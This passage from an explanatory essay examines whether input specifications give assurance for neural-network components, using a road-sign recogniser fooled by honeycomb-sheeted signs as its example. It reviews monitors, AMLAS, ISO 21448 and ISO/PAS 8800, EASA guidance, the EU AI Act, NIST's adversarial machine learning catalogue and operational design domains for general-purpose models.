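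A monitor might detect honeycomb signs more reliably than attacks, because nobody designed the signs to evade it and they are unusual in the features the network uses. If it rejected them, the car could slow down or alert the driver. But if the monitor also rejected 5% of ordinary signs, a driver who passes 20 of them a day would get about one false alarm a day. On the roads represented in the makers' test, it would reject about 5,000 ordinary signs for every honeycomb sign it caught. The makers would also need evidence of how often the monitor misses, which a test can provide only for the distribution it samples.

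### Errors by people and ordinary software

People also misread road signs, and valid inputs can trigger bugs in ordinary programs. We still license drivers and sell software, so it may seem unfair to hold such errors against a neural network.

The weakest conclusion also applies to conventional programs, because a precondition never guarantees a result by itself. With Hoare's division program or a sorting program, though, a developer can read the code to see how the stated conditions relate to the program's behaviour. The separation premise is much less of a problem for such programs, because a developer who finds a bug can usually trace it to a line of code and describe which inputs it affects.

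A specification built from the conditions that trouble human drivers can give assurance about a human driver because it separates hard cases from easy ones fairly well. Some of the perturbations that fool networks can also fool people slightly, but a driver who passes a test on smooth signs will almost certainly recognise a honeycomb one.

Human errors are also less uniform than the recogniser's. If one driver in a thousand overlooks a particular sign, the next driver will probably see it, but every copy of the recogniser has the same weights, so they will all tend to fail on the same sign. Dong and colleagues suggest average human performance as a benchmark for acceptable risk, but a recogniser could comfortably beat that average and still miss every honeycomb sign in the town.

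### Insufficient, of little value or useless

The argument's premises establish that meeting the input specification is not enough for assurance. A valid input can get a wrong output, the stated conditions may not reveal which inputs will, and a test result may not carry over to the customer's roads. Concluding that meeting the specification adds little, or that it is useless, would require further assumptions.

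The assurance gained from meeting the specification depends on how much it lowers the probability of an error. Suppose a tenth of the images a car records are outside the recogniser's domain, because of darkness, rain or distance, and the recogniser gets 10% of these out-of-domain images wrong. The table compares its error rate on all images with its error rate on images that meet the specification.

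| Setting | All images | Images that meet the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Roads like those in the test | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| Town with honeycomb signs | 5.5% | 5% |
| Undefended network, attacker who can alter every image file | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

On roads like those in the test, keeping to the specification cuts the error rate by a factor of 1,000. In the town it hardly helps, and against the attacker it doesn't help at all. So the claim that meeting the specification adds little is true only in some settings, and the makers can't tell from the specification which kind a customer has.

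An input specification is still useful. The case in the first row depends on one, because the car needs a criterion for when to stop relying on the recogniser. A specification also defines the population over which an error rate is measured and the region that a proof covers, as the ACAS Xu results show. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use the named conditions while the car is moving. Sensors measure the light, rain and fog, and a statistical model combines the readings with evidence from development to estimate how far to trust the object detector at that moment. That estimate can warn of fog, but it would be the same for a honeycomb sign as for a smooth one.

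## What safety standards and laws ask for besides an input description

People who write safety standards for learned components generally assume that a component will get some valid inputs wrong. Besides an input description, they ask for evidence of how the component behaves and a surrounding system that can cope with its mistakes. They differ over inputs an attacker chose. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing hostile agents in those surroundings from harming the system. An altered stop sign involves both, because someone attacks the car and the car may then hit someone.

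### What AMLAS requires

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for building a safety case for a learned component. The method has six stages, from the safety requirements of the whole system to deployment.

Under AMLAS, engineers first work out how the component's errors could contribute to an accident, then set requirements for the outputs that matter. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less serious than reading it as 70. The requirements must cover both performance and robustness. A performance requirement might be to detect people in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Robustness means performing well on inputs that differ from the training data but resemble them, such as people in unusual poses. AMLAS sets no thresholds, so engineers have to derive them from the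 level of risk acceptable for the system.

The engineers must also check that their data cover the domain, by listing the ways in which inputs can vary. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a recogniser for 43 kinds of road sign. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, there are

$$43 \times 7 \times 7 \times 8 = 16{,}856$$

combinations. A systematic check might reveal that the data include no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning, a gap that an overall accuracy figure would conceal. It would not reveal a lack of signs with honeycomb sheeting, because sheeting isn't on the list. Every addition to the list is also expensive. Just two types of sheeting would double the number of combinations.

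AMLAS requires three separate sets of data. Developers build the model with the first and test it themselves with the second. Other people collect the third, the verification data, and keep it hidden from the developers. These people look for realistic ways for the model to fail, including conditions that rarely occur together, such as fog, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road. Hawkins and colleagues explain that developers who know about a failing example can find a model that gets it right without fixing the wider class of failures it belongs to. Similarly, KataGo learned to resist the original ring attack and then lost to new versions of it. Hidden data can expose a narrow fix like this, but only if it includes other examples from the same class.

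Under AMLAS, engineers can use mathematical proofs as evidence if they justify how the proven property represents the safety requirement. Hawkins and colleagues doubt that most proofs about images would qualify. A proof that a network's answer stays the same under pixel changes of less than 0.06 to one picture is weak evidence of how the network will perform in rain.

### Designing a system that tolerates wrong outputs

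The last stage of AMLAS requires the system around the model to monitor the assumptions behind the safety case, for example by handing control back to the driver when it gets too dark. The system must also remain acceptably safe when the model produces the wrong outputs that the engineers have predicted.

One of the examples is a pedestrian detector that can't reach its required accuracy of 80% on every frame, so the car takes a majority vote over several frames. Suppose the sign recogniser is right on 80% of frames and the car uses 15 of them. If the errors were independent, the vote would be right about 99.6% of the time. But the recogniser gets a honeycomb sign wrong in every frame, so the vote is wrong too.

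It would work better here to design the car to tolerate the recogniser's errors whatever their cause. The makers can predict that the recogniser will sometimes miss a stop sign without knowing that honeycomb sheeting will be the reason. A car that also consults a map of stop signs could still stop when the recogniser misses one. AMLAS lets engineers set less demanding requirements for the learned component when there is such a backup, provided the backup is not itself a learned component. That condition is sensible because a second network trained on similar pictures might well miss the same signs, just as DenseNet-121 failed on nearly all the photographs selected with ResNet-50. A map may be out of date, but the sheeting has no effect on it.

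AMLAS (Hawkins et al.) treats adversarial inputs as a safety matter when they could make the system dangerous. It lists adversarial behaviour, noise and complex surroundings among the causes of faulty inputs that engineers must consider. Under AMLAS, other security requirements belong in the safety case only if they affect how dangerous the model's outputs could be.

### Road vehicles and aircraft

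The main safety standard for electronics in cars, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. But a recogniser can misread a sign without malfunctioning, when the camera works and the computer runs the network as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, either because a function isn't good enough for the situations in which it is used or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Hawkins and colleagues list its 2019 forerunner among the documents to use alongside AMLAS.

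ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers have to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is low. A honeycomb sign starts out as an unknown hazardous scenario. If a test driver comes across one and someone identifies the sheeting as the cause, the scenario becomes known and the makers can retrain the network or add a backup. The argument about scenarios nobody has found still relies largely on testing, so it depends on whether the test roads resemble the roads customers drive on.

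ISO/PAS 8800 extends this approach to AI components. Kaakai and colleagues listed it as under development in 2023, and ISO published it in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement than a full standard. It covers a component's whole life cycle, including safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring on the road, and calls for an argument that connects the evidence.

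Both documents treat an error on an ordinary valid input as a safety matter. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and deliberate attacks on vehicles fall mainly under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. This division is awkward for physical attacks. Safety engineers are responsible if a striped fence behind a stop sign confuses a car's stereo camera, unless someone painted the stripes to cause a crash, in which case security engineers are responsible even though the camera records the same picture. A carmaker therefore needs the two teams to share their findings.

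Guidance from EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, goes further by defining domains for the separate parts of a system. Kaakai and colleagues distinguish the domain of the model from that of a constituent, which also includes the software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. In their take-off example, the constituent's domain extends below sea level, but there are too few data from there to train on. The designers therefore restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above, and the constituent has to handle lower altitudes in some other way. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for inputs that fit the described domain but would have been excluded if the description had included another parameter. For example, a domain described only by altitude and speed ignores air temperature, so in warm air the model may receive values that look normal but don't suit the conditions.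 They warn that monitors may be unable to detect such inputs in operation, because engineers who knew about the missing parameter would already have added it to the description. They propose a more thorough search for parameters during development and checks on the model's output. These categories concern safety and don't separate accidents from attacks, but EASA's guidance treats attacks as information security risks that can also affect safety.

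### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act legally requires some of these practices for high-risk systems, which include AI used in credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and the instructions for use must state each system's accuracy.

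The Act covers adversarial examples in the paragraph on cybersecurity. According to the official text, as reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, technical solutions for AI-specific weaknesses "shall include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several threats. One is "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act also calls "adversarial examples or model evasion".

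The word "designed" excludes natural adversarial examples. If a program misreads a scan of a fused kidney, the error falls under the accuracy and robustness requirements instead. The Act thus treats adversarial examples as a security matter, although it regulates high-risk systems largely to protect health, safety and rights.

"Where appropriate" is also vague. The article sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, and current methods cannot prevent every such error. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the difficulties of applying these provisions. Until technical standards specify the details, a provider has to decide which attacks are plausible for its product and justify the measures it takes.

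These duties don't apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Council of the European Union, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

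Even then, Article 15 wouldn't directly bind the sign recogniser's makers, because the Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety legislation. Lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they add rules on AI to that legislation.

### NIST on the limits of defences

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), covers adversarial examples (under the name "evasion attacks") as well as attacks on training data and on privacy. The catalogue is voluntary guidance, not a legal standard.

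The catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues is mainly a security document, and it excludes flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy. It therefore covers a honeycomb sign that an attacker put up to exploit the weakness, but not the same sign put up by the local authority. Vassilev and colleagues add that resistance to attacks can also matter for safety, and that how the two fit together still needs work.

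The catalogue includes attacks by real criminals, who used much simpler methods than most researchers do. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing gradients. In another case, US prosecutors said a man wore wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. A developer who tested these systems only with faint computed noise would have learned little about either attack.

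Vassilev and colleagues consider three types of defence resilient enough to be promising: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. All three reduce accuracy or require more computation. They say that designing models that resist evasion and stay accurate is an open problem. For many tasks, no learning algorithm has been proven secure, so they describe designing defences as "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process". A defence also has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet.

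They also point out that an adversarial example can come from the same distribution as the training data, so a monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs may let it through. They advise organisations that rely on models in high-stakes settings to consider measures beyond adversarial testing, but don't prescribe how much risk to accept, since that depends on the use. One such measure is making the system tolerate wrong outputs, as AMLAS requires. This works even against a new attack, as long as the engineers have planned for the output it causes.

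### Models that accept any text or image

The makers of a sign recogniser can say what its pictures should show, but the general-purpose models behind chatbots accept any text, and often any image. Their developers can describe the inputs by format, such as text up to a certain length and pictures in common file types. Programmers can use this description to check which files the model can process, but it excludes nothing that a user could submit through the interface.

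If the declared domain is only a format, the precondition $P$ in Hoare's notation is true of every input in that format, so the developer would have to promise the result $R$ for all of them. For a 224-by-224-pixel image input like CLIP's, that means more than $10^{362{,}000}$ arrays. Almost all of them are static, which CLIP can still match strongly to a caption. For text, $R$ is hard even to define, because many requests have no single correct answer. A format also doesn't specify a population over which testers could measure an error rate, because it doesn't indicate whether users will ask for recipes or medical advice.

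Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to carry out adversarial testing, reduce serious risks and protect the models against cyberattacks. Unlike Article 15, which covers high-risk systems, it doesn't require a stated level of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Khlaaf, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, proposed giving such models an operational design domain. The argument starts from aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and nobody tries to certify a generic vehicle for every purpose. Similarly, Khlaaf would have assessors carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model. The description of each use has five parts:

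- the field of application, with 17 examples such as law and human health
- the people involved, including users, those who label data and those whom the model's outputs concern
- the part of the system where a hazard could arise, such as the training data or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as race and disability
- assets that need protection, such as data and computing equipment

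Assessors write down what could go wrong in each combination. They rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, add safeguards, and repeat until the remaining risk is acceptable. Khlaaf counts a security threat as a type of hazard, so the same assessment can cover both accidents and attacks.

One worked example is a skin cancer classifier whose training data don't properly represent some groups. Using it on patients with non-white skin may lead to a missed cancer, a hazard that Khlaaf's template rates as critical in severity and probable. A specification of only "photographs of skin" would include these patients without drawing attention to them. Because race is on the list, assessors have to consider it before anyone has collected a failure. Like AMLAS's list of variations, though, the method gives assessors no prompt to think of something like honeycomb sheeting.

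### What such a domain would and would not achieve

An operational design domain could exclude whole uses. An insurance company might approve a model for sorting letters from customers and forbid its use for reading medical scans. Testers could then collect letters in the proportions that the company receives them and measure an error rate that reflects the company's use. If the company needs only text, it might also switch off image inputs, which would remove every attack that relies on a picture. This could help considerably, because Vassilev and colleagues report that combining text and images doesn't by itself make a model more robust, that attackers can alter both at once, and that adversarial training may require too much computation to be practical as the number of combinations grows.

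A general-purpose model approved for only one task would still make errors on valid inputs. The restriction gives it at best the kind of domain that the sign recogniser already has. If a hospital had approved one of the multimodal models of 2025 only for counting kidneys on scans, the model would still have missed nearly every fused pair. Even the ACAS Xu networks, which have five numerical inputs, violated some of the properties engineers had specified.

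The boundary would also be hard to enforce. A program can easily reject an image file, but deciding whether a message is a genuine customer's letter means interpreting it, probably with another learned model that makes its own mistakes. Even if that check worked, an attacker could write a genuine letter and word it to get the wrong result. That letter would be inside the domain, just as a patch on the wall is within the recogniser's specification.

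Finally, the method needs a likelihood for each hazard, but Khlaaf treats how to find one as out of scope. Khlaaf explains that a learned model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so engineers can't work out its failure rate from the design. They also can't use the methods for hardware, because hardware parts wear out at random and at rates manufacturers know, while software fails systematically, in the same way whenever the same conditions recur. The insurance company would therefore have to estimate the likelihood from its own letters, and repeat the estimate whenever its customers began to write about something new.
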